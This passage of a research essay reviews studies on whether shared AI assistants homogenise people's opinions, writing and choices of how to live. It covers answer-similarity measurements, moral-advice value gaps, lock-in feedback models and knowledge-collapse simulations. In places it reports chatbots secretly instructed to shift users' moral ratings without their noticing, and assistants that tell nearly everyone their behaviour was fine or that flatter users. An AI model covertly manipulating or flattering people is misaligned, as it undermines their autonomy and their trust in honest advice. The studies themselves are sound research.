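Jiang and colleagues also tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. They used software to score the similarity of the answers, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, even though the researchers had chosen settings that encourage variety. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Someone who gets the same answer from three assistants may therefore have little more than one independent opinion.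 The researchers suspect that the models share training data or have learned from each other's output, but the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check.

A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. In the original research, about 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.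 So some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in only 13.6 percent, and many rarer images appeared, such as a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. These are fair corrections, but four in five answers sharing an image is still a lot of agreement.

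Their more serious objection is that nobody has measured how often people would choose a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them. If they were right, researchers may soon find it hard to learn how varied people's unaided answers are.

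Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas hardly rose, and most people probably don't think to ask.

Researchers without a human baseline can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of models for solutions to climate change, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They use the earlier version's range of solutions as the baseline, and conclude that a model specialised in climate questions can help preserve a broader range.

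Models don't always converge when they have a longer task and more choices to make. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent planned and ran its own analyses, starting from scratch twenty times. Codex ran an average of 18 analyses per attempt and Claude Code ran 53, compared with an average of 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and Claude Code exceeded it, while both reached broadly similar estimates to the humans.

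This is a good counterexample to the idea that AI always settles on one approach, though more analyses aren't necessarily more varied. Codex used ordinary linear regression, a standard technique, in 95 percent of its attempts. The agents could also search the web, where the human teams' study was already available.

The experiment also shows that varied methods don't guarantee independent conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its attempts that endorsed the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 percent, although its estimates barely changed. A reader could mistake twenty such reports for separate confirmations, when their agreement would come from one sentence in the instructions.

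### Ten values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models' moral advice with a human baseline. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a popular Reddit forum where people describe a dispute, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. They also collected 51,776 human verdicts on these dilemmas, with reasons. They asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then used software to sort the values in the reasons into 60 kinds.

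| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied far more heavily on popular values and neglected the rest. Based on each value's share of mentions, two of the models' mentions picked at random would name the same value about one time in ten, compared with about one time in forty for people.

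The models' verdicts matched people's well when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly split, even the GPT models, which were among the best, differed from them by an average of about 34 percentage points in how often they judged the behaviour acceptable. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the gap only to about 30 points. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Ten people who took such a dispute to the same assistant might therefore all be told that they had done nothing wrong, even though a group of ten friends would probably have been divided.

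Comparing thousands of people with one model asked repeatedly is right if people who used to ask different friends now ask the same assistant, even though the people will naturally vary more. A bigger problem is that the people and the models read different versions of the dilemmas. Russo and colleagues had an AI rewrite each dilemma in more general terms so that the models wouldn't recognise posts they had seen in training. The commenters had read the originals, whose extra details may have brought more values to mind. Reddit commenters are also unrepresentative of people in general, though a more representative sample would probably have been even more varied. The gap between the people and the models is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

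The direction of the advice matters as well as its variety. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums to three models from different companies. The models had to choose between two options, such as moving to a city for a more fulfilling life or staying in a small town for stability. All three favoured exploration and personal growth over care and connection with others, the values that lost most often overall.

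If many people followed such advice, more would leave their home towns and difficult friends. But Chen and colleagues had no human choices for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have chosen differently. People who write to a forum about a friendship may be in an unusually bad one, where leaving is often good advice. One of the three models, GPT-4o, also labelled the value each option expressed, though human checkers accepted 92 percent of a sample of its labels.

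### Essays from India and America

Machines wrote most of the texts discussed so far, but *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment on people. In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model tended to suggest pizza or sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

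The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. The Indians moved further towards the Americans' natural style than the Americans moved towards theirs. The researchers also trained a program to identify a writer's country from the leave emails. It was right for 83 percent of the emails written without AI but only 60 percent of those written with it, and guessing would be right about half the time. The emails mentioned no festivals or foods, so the suggestions had affected more than the choice of subject.

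The statistical test makes this result look more certain than it is. The researchers treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent cases, although only 118 people had written them. Galton raised a similar problem about comparisons between societies. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is still the best estimate of the effect.

It is also unclear how much the writers themselves had changed. On average, about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays came straight from the suggestions, so some of the similarity is the same machine's phrasing repeated across essays. The participants were doing a paid task, and the suggestions let the Indians finish 35 percent faster. Nobody checked whether the participants' own writing had changed a week later, when they no longer had the suggestions.

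Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether a second assistant would help. They had 247 people write two short essays, on topics such as what students should learn at school. Some wrote alone, some had advice from either ChatGPT or Claude, and some had advice from both, with each assistant in a different role (for example, one concentrating on imagination and the other on structure). They then extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar those ideas were across writers.

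The average similarity between essays was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 for those who used one AI assistant and 0.737 for those who used two. Essays written with one or two assistants were better than those written alone. This suggests that using two assistants can improve essays without the loss of variety seen with one, even though everyone in the last group used the same two.

But the evidence for that is weak. A difference as large as the one between one assistant and two would arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100, and the experiment can't show whether the second assistant or the separate roles caused it. More of the people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused. The experiment may also understate the effect of a single assistant, because the people who had only one were divided between ChatGPT and Claude. If they had all used the same one, their ideas might have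 been more alike.

### What people leave to the assistant

The largest of these studies of people's work found convergence in details but not in ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors try to solve the same data problem. He first examined the seed, a number that many programs need to make their random steps repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked to use 42, after a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42 percent of the programs that set a seed used 42, and by May 2026 about 92 percent did.

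Burtch then compared whole programs by their literal wording, such as the names of variables, and by their general approach to the problem. Programs in the same contest grew more alike in wording, but he found no comparable change in approach. The pattern was the same among people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

One of Burtch's measures showed no clear change in the variety of approaches, but its margin of error is wide enough to allow a noticeable fall. Contests with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches, though the association was about half as strong as for wording. His other measure, which estimates how many separate directions the programs spread out in, supports his conclusion better because it fell clearly for wording and not at all for approach.

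Burtch's explanation is that people choose the method themselves and leave the seed to the assistant, so only the choices they delegate converge. This would also explain why suggestions that finish people's sentences make their writing styles more alike. Kaggle competitors have a strong reason to keep control of the method, because they win by doing better than everyone else. Burtch accepts that people who trust the assistant's judgement more than their own may delegate the method too.

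That matters for advice about how to live. Someone who has decided to leave her job and asks an AI assistant for help with her resignation letter delegates only the wording, while someone who asks whether to leave may be delegating the decision.

### Changing people's minds

Conversations with a chatbot can change people's moral opinions. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with another that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5, and argued that acts rated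 below 5 were worse than the participant thought.

Forty-seven people returned after two weeks. The ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 of these people had given ratings that it tried to raise, and those rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts they had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. The participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

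The experiment is evidence that a chatbot can influence moral opinions, but it doesn't show which way an ordinary assistant would move them. For the 26 people who gave both high and low ratings, the average gap between the two shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3, but the researchers had told the chatbot to push every rating towards the opposite end of the scale. If they had told it to make harsh judges harsher and lenient ones more lenient, it might have driven opinions apart just as well. The gap is also between ratings of different acts, whereas convergence in a population would mean that different people came to agree about the same act.

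The size of the effect is also in some doubt. When people rate something twice, unusually high or low ratings tend to drift back towards the middle without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this out. But their neutral conversations are a poor test of this drift, because ratings in those conversations started close to the middle, at about 5.5.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing convergence, because everyone in a group heard the same answers. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of these, the answers participants heard went against what people there usually think. Some participants heard the answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Others heard them from recordings in a robotic voice, which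 they believed was an AI. The recordings gave either bare answers or answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

On the researchers' scale, where a lower score means more conformity, people who heard the actors averaged 1.12, those who heard the AI's reasons averaged 1.23, and those who heard only its answers averaged 1.56. An AI that gave reasons was about as influential as a unanimous group of people, but its influence seemed to be of a different kind. In the video calls, 56 percent of the answers people spoke aloud differed from what they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6 percent when the AI gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people went along with the group to avoid disapproval but were persuaded by the AI. If so, the AI's influence is a greater threat to variety, because people who only pretend to agree can still live differently in private.

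That inference is plausible, but the conformity scores are hard to interpret. The researchers say they took their benchmark answers from people who had received no advice, yet they count closeness to those answers as conformity to advice meant to contradict them. They also didn't test whether the changes lasted. Because they wrote the advice themselves, they show, like Teng and colleagues, what a machine could do if someone used it to push everybody in one direction. Real assistants may not do this, but if they do, they will probably meet less resistance, because the values they favour are already popular.

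### Asking for advice and taking it

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. 404 Media and others reported the study that November. In the typical country, 68 percent had asked AI for advice about a worry or a decision, and 33 percent had used it as a companion or friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. Daily use of AI for any purpose ranged from 20 percent in the United States and Britain to 39 percent in Brazil.

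These figures are rough. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that in 14 of the 16 countries the survey was online and did not choose people at random, so it may have attracted people who use AI more than most. In the other two, Kenya and South Africa, interviewers questioned representative samples face to face. Having asked for advice once also doesn't mean that someone relies on it.

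The survey shows that assistants have the opportunity to influence a great many decisions, but not that young people follow the advice or that those who do make more similar choices. Those who used AI as a companion had about 70 percent higher odds of reporting a high level of loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI use made them lonelier. In the typical country, 93 percent had a close friend they saw in person, so most could still get advice from a person.

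It is uncertain whether AI assistants narrow or widen the range of ways people live, because the effect depends on whose advice they replace. A student who used to hear a dozen opinions from friends may now hear one. A girl in a strict religious town, where everyone she knows would give the same answer, may learn from an assistant that other lives are possible. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare the jobs, homes and relationships they chose with and without an assistant's advice. Counting how many people ask for advice or measuring how similar their essays are can't show which is more common.

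## Whether shared AI would destroy the evidence

There are no long-term studies of how people live to test the fear that shared AI assistants would destroy the evidence from different ways of life, so it rests on several predictions. People would imagine fewer ways to live, and so try fewer. They would judge the results with help from the same assistants, then publish reports that look independent but share a source. Any of these predictions could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, an assistant might narrow what people imagine but still help those who try something unusual to record honestly how it went.

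### From imagining a life to reading about one

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to narrow the alternatives it offers. When Peter and colleagues asked about climate change, trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often than versions without this training, but mentioned alternative economic systems and social or political change less often. On poverty and homelessness, the training favoured job retraining and a universal basic income over reforming pensions or the role of landlords. A basic income would be a large change, so the training doesn't simply favour the way things are.

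People can still think of things that an assistant leaves out. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that repeatedly seeing similar answers would make people less able to consider other possibilities, but this is a position paper and doesn't measure that effect.

Someone who has thought of an unusual way of life may also decide not to try it, because an assistant can tell her how it would probably go. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes an economic model of this problem by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. An AI recommendation may help the patient just as much without adding to that knowledge. As doctors put in less effort, their shared knowledge decays, and the AI's recommendations, which draw on it, get worse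 too. Similarly, a family that joins a shared household for its own benefit also lets its neighbours see what happens, which they can't do if the family asks an assistant and stays at home.

How much of the evidence shared AI would destroy depends on why people make the effort to produce it. Doctors who keep investigating out of curiosity or professional duty prevent the collapse. Many experiments in living have been protected in a similar way. The Harmonists and the founders of the kibbutzim, for example, acted on conviction, and an AI assistant's forecast would probably not have stopped them. A forecast would more easily deter people who are merely curious about communal life.

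Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, calculates how many people would still find things out for themselves if they could ask a language model. In his model, learning a fact firsthand takes effort, asking takes almost none, and the next language model trains on what people write. More people ask until asking is no better than finding out. If the effort of finding out offsets 30 percent of the value of a right answer, the language model's accuracy settles at 70 percent, and people end up no better off than before they had it. If 5 percent of facts change between one language model and the next, about 12 percent of people still find out for themselves.

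Learning something by living in a commune takes much more effort than looking up a fact. If the effort rises to 60 percent, Le's formula gives an accuracy of only 40 percent, and fewer than 4 percent of people still find out for themselves. Nobody has tested this on real users, and the result that nobody gains holds only if learning takes everyone the same effort. When the effort differs, people who would find it hardest to learn for themselves do benefit from asking.

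Suppose some families set up shared households. People from two of these households, who have never met, ask the same AI assistant whether the arrangement is working. If the assistant gives unusual weight to autonomy, it may tell both that their shared evenings are a burden. The verdicts would not be independent of each other, even though the households are.

The form of the reports can also become uniform. Simpson (2024), in *The Connected City of Ideas*, imagines a communication network called the System. Nearly everyone uses it and hardly anything is censored, but it standardises the style and format of what people say. He thinks that even if people could express any opinion, they would lose something valuable, because some ideas come across well only in a particular medium, such as a documentary or a long conversation. If everyone read about communes in five-line summaries, they might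 never learn of members' quiet resentment over who does the washing-up.

Reports can share a source even when people write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes her own article from it. AI-text detectors wouldn't flag the article, although its substance came from the AI. Articles by writers who all relied on Google's top results also shared sources, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

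Suppose a thousand people publish verdicts on shared households, and each has a 50 percent chance of having taken the verdict from the same assistant. The correlation between any two verdicts is then 0.5 squared, or 0.25, and by the formula for effective sample size, the thousand count as at most four independent verdicts. If the chance is 20 percent, they count as at most 25.

The ceiling is this low only because readers can't tell which verdicts people copied. If they could, they would set those aside and still have about 500 independent ones. A shared assistant that has learned from thousands of honest records may also judge better than any single household.

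### When people and an AI count the same evidence twice

Assistants also learn from the people who copy them, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out what can happen as a result.

Suppose 100 people and one AI are all trying to estimate the same number, such as the share of families that would thrive in a shared household. They keep taking noisy measurements that are right on average. Each person's private estimate is the average of her own measurements. Her overall belief combines this estimate with the AI's belief, discounted by her trust in the AI, λ2. If λ2 is 1, she takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, and if it is 0.2, she counts only a fifth of it. The AI in turn learns from everyone's overall beliefs, discounted by its trust in each person, λ1.

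The problem arises because people and the AI each treat the other's belief as new evidence. Suppose a woman tells the AI that shared households usually fail, and the AI includes her opinion in its own belief. When it tells her that belief, she becomes more confident, even though it is partly based on her own opinion.

In one round trip, the AI weights each person's confidence by λ1, adds the results, and sends the total back to everyone. Each person then weights that total by λ2. With N participants, including the AI, each round trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2.

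| People sharing the AI | Trust in each direction | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 | The echo fades and beliefs approach the truth |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | The boundary, where beliefs still approach the truth |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4 | The echo grows and a false belief sets in |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | The echo fades quickly |

At a trust of 0.2, borrowed confidence quadruples on every round trip, while confidence from real measurements grows only at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. At 0.05, borrowed confidence shrinks to a quarter of its size on every round trip and dies away. Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to cross, since with 100 people, trust on each side need only be slightly above 0.1.

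As printed, their theorem is that people's private estimates never reach the truth. They can't mean this, because the average of unbiased measurements approaches the truth as measurements accumulate, whatever anyone believes, and their proof deals with people's overall beliefs. So in this model experience survives, since each person's own record gets steadily more accurate, but uptake fails, because the shared belief outweighs that record.

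In this theorem, a belief is false if it isn't exactly true, even if it is close. At a trust of 0.2, each round of measurements in the model counts about half as much as the round before, so the first few rounds largely determine what everyone ends up believing. After a thousand rounds, the people have taken 100,000 measurements, but their shared belief contains only as much information as a few hundred of them. If one measurement is typically off by 10 points, the shared belief will typically be off by less than 1 point.

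That would be good enough for many purposes. The error becomes serious if the early measurements share a bias, as they would if only enthusiasts had joined shared households, or if the right answer later changes. This is because the group is by then too confident for any realistic amount of new evidence to change its mind.

The result also depends on the AI treating 100 people who agree as 100 separate witnesses. If it averaged their beliefs instead, each person would count for one hundredth and the product would equal λ2. Beliefs would then run away only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, so it would be a mistake to predict a catastrophe by putting a billion users into the formula and leaving the trust at 0.2.

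In one respect, though, real life could be worse than the model. People in the model keep measuring regardless of what they believe, but someone who is sure that shared households fail won't join one. Nobody then gets the evidence that would correct the mistake, as when researchers in Zollman's model give up on a treatment. On the other hand, people don't usually discount their own misery as the equations require. A man who hates his life in a commune is likely to leave, however confident his assistant is that communes work.

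### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, every person consulted an authority, played by the same language model, which had learned its views from the group, and then updated their opinions. On all four questions, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. In one case, opinions that began in two opposed camps were tightly bunched after 200 rounds.

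The simulated people's extreme views may come from their instructions. The researchers told them to take an "unambiguous stance," not to call the issue complex, and to state their belief in fewer than ten words, which leaves little room for a moderate view. The simulated people also never received any evidence from outside the conversation. The simulation therefore shows a group talking itself into agreement, but it can't show whether the group's belief is locked in, because that depends on whether contrary experience would have changed the group's mind.

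To study real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They picked out the ideas related to morality, politics or religion in users' own messages and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5.

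The researchers then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions learn from users and pass those opinions back, variety should begin to fall faster after each switch. It did so all three times on their main measure, though other measures agreed less well. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users, allowing for differences between individuals. All six measures of variety pointed downward after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

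Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right because they can't say why the variety dropped, and something else may have changed around the same dates. Their measure also tracks which subjects people raised, not what they thought about them. If more people asked about abortion and fewer about fasting, variety could fall while opinions on both stayed as divided as before.

### How rare knowledge disappears

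Even a true belief can crowd out others. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) is about knowledge that people stop looking for because more ordinary knowledge is easier to get.

He represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people buys a sample from the whole curve, buys a cheaper AI sample from the middle only, or buys nothing. They earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample earns more. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that what the public knows at that point covers the whole curve.

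Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two match, to 1, where they have nothing in common. After nine generations the gap was 0.09 when the AI samples cost as much as the others, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

The loss grew worse over time only when new generations arrived. Without them, the tails still got thinner. This is close to Mill's last warning, that people who no longer see diversity soon become unable to conceive of it. A child who grows up where everyone lives in a small family flat, and whose assistant only suggests ways to improve one, has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

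Peterson's standard case is severe, however, because his AI leaves out more than two fifths of the curve. When it left out only the rarest knowledge, the effect was minimal. People who quickly learned which samples were worth more also did much better, since neglected knowledge becomes more valuable as fewer people have it. In the model, the tails are also always part of the truth, whereas many unusual ideas about how to live are rare because people have tried them and been miserable.

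### Uniform and personal advice

Both models leave out how the parts of a plan fit together. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 researchers who each had to make 20 choices between two options, such as which animals to test a drug on and how to recruit patients. How well one choice worked could depend on others. An AI could advise on ten of the choices. In each round a researcher might copy a more successful colleague, change one choice within her own expertise or ask the AI.

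The first AI they tested advised everyone to copy the same ten choices, those of whoever was doing best. This cut transient diversity by 25 percent on average compared with communities that had no AI. It still improved the final results when those ten choices depended little on the other ten and researchers asked for advice only moderately often. When the two halves of the problem depended on each other more, the advice was useless or harmful. Either way, it gave researchers early gains, but in communities with broad expertise these often turned into losses because everyone had settled on a solution too soon.

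Few decisions about how to live can be made separately from others. The kibbutzim had to build larger apartments before their children could sleep at home, and the children's houses were part of a plan to free women for work. A practice that succeeds in one community may fail for a family that copies it without the community's other practices.

The second AI calculated the single change that would most help each researcher, given all her other choices. This helped under a much wider range of conditions and sometimes even increased diversity a little. But personal advice is easier to give in the simulation than in life, because the AI has complete information about each researcher's situation and the effect of every change, and the researchers can see at once whether they are better off. An assistant that advises a couple to move to a commune lacks that information, and the couple may need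 years to find out whether the advice was right. Fazelpour and colleagues also warn that they have left out one of the main dangers of personalization, that it may reinforce what people already believe.

### Why the variety might survive

Assistants could increase variety by making unusual lives easier to try. An assistant can explain planning law, draft the rules of a housing co-operative and help twenty scattered people who want the same thing to find one another. The women of the Jane Club needed Hull House to supply their furniture and first month's rent, and many other groups must have never found such help. Assistants can also translate a small community's records for readers abroad. Railways and newspapers spread news of unusual lives in Mill's day, though they also spread the pressure to conform. But advice and paperwork are a small part of what it takes to found a commune. Assistants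 don't make land cheaper or shorten the years needed to see how the commune turns out.

Personal assistants might also keep people different. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalization merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but under their own formula the small ones are much less dangerous. With one person and one assistant, N − 1 is 1, so a trust of 0.2 gives 0.04. Beliefs run away only if λ1λ2 exceeds 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. That might happen if an assistant flatters its user and the user defers to it, but it requires much more trust than the mild mutual trust that is enough in a group of 100.

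If each person's AI assistant keeps telling her that her way of life was right all along, people may each get stuck with a mistake. Their mistakes would still differ, so there would be more to compare than if everyone were caught in one large feedback loop, but people would be less likely to learn from the comparison. If the assistants are all versions of the same language model, however, their users may be less varied than they look.

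Good evidence should also reduce variety somewhat. The kibbutzim gave up communal sleeping and became more alike, and few of the people who had tried it would call that a loss. Fazelpour and colleagues found that diversity sometimes fell because the AI had steered everyone towards better choices. So a fall in variety doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. It matters more whether people agreed before or after trying the alternatives, and whether a bad result would still change their minds.

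Finally, some people will not use an assistant, whether for religious reasons, because they dislike the companies, or because they prefer to ask their families. A few such groups could provide very valuable evidence, as did the few kibbutzim that always let children sleep at home. If a thousand verdicts with a shared source provide as much evidence as four independent ones, ten communities that had developed separately and never consulted an assistant would provide more than twice as much.

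People who abstain from AI also differ from their neighbours in other ways. If a strict religious community without AI has happier children, the cause may be its faith, its large families or the departure of unhappy members. Outsiders also have to learn about the community's experience, and many would do so by asking an AI assistant. So abstainers do more to preserve different ways of life than to help others compare them or learn from them.

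### Protecting the evidence

Having several different assistants is a weaker safeguard if they tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two of five assistants have a correlation of 0.7, the five are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent advisers. To gain much, people would need assistants with different training. The specialised climate model that Peter and colleagues favour is one example, though it too distorted how often alternative economic systems came up. Telling general models to brainstorm first helped less. In the simulation of science, an AI that picked at random among the top tenth of researchers' solutions helped only where the problem could be split neatly into parts.

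Assistants could also show users how common the AI's answers are. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a writing tool that generates twelve answers to a request and displays them on a map, marking the zone where the usual ones cluster. Users move a slider to get text further from that zone. Of 16 people who tried it, 11 said they would use the strongest setting for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for ordinary AI output.

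A similar display might show someone that eleven of twelve answers advised her to leave her home town. That would be useful, because she couldn't learn it from a single answer. But the display shows what a language model usually writes, which may differ from what people have found out. An answer's distance from the usual one also doesn't indicate its quality, so a slider that moves life advice away from the consensus would eventually produce terrible advice.

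Developers can also train assistants to respect many ways of life and to help people reach their own conclusions. This should protect users with unusual aims from constant pressure to give them up, but it doesn't by itself make the advice varied. If a million people ask whether to join a commune and all receive the same balanced answer with the same four considerations, they may all weigh those four and overlook any others.

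Records of outcomes would protect the evidence more directly, because people could use them to check an assistant's advice without living through the experiment. Le's model supports this. If finding out uses up 30 percent of a right answer's value but checking uses up only 5 percent, people who check and correct wrong answers raise the average payoff from 70 to 93 percent of that value, and checking persists because it benefits the people who do it. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) reports a related result from simulations of shared online archives, where stricter rules about what an archive accepts prevented most of the loops that led to collapse.

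The most useful records would describe events without interpreting them, such as how often the children cried, who did the cooking and how many people left. They would also include whether the writer had consulted an assistant, so that readers could separate copied verdicts from independent ones. The model of lock-in also gives people a reason to write down their own experience before they ask the AI for its view. The loop exists because the AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced. If people gave it only their private estimates, it would have 100 independent sources and would count nothing twice.

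It is harder to separate experience from an AI's influence in people's views about how to live than in measurements. A woman who has talked to an assistant every day since she was twelve can't easily say which of her opinions about marriage came from experience. Checking is also slower and more expensive than Le assumes. A record of how children fare in a shared household takes twenty years to complete, so people deciding where to live next spring can use only records that somebody began long ago.
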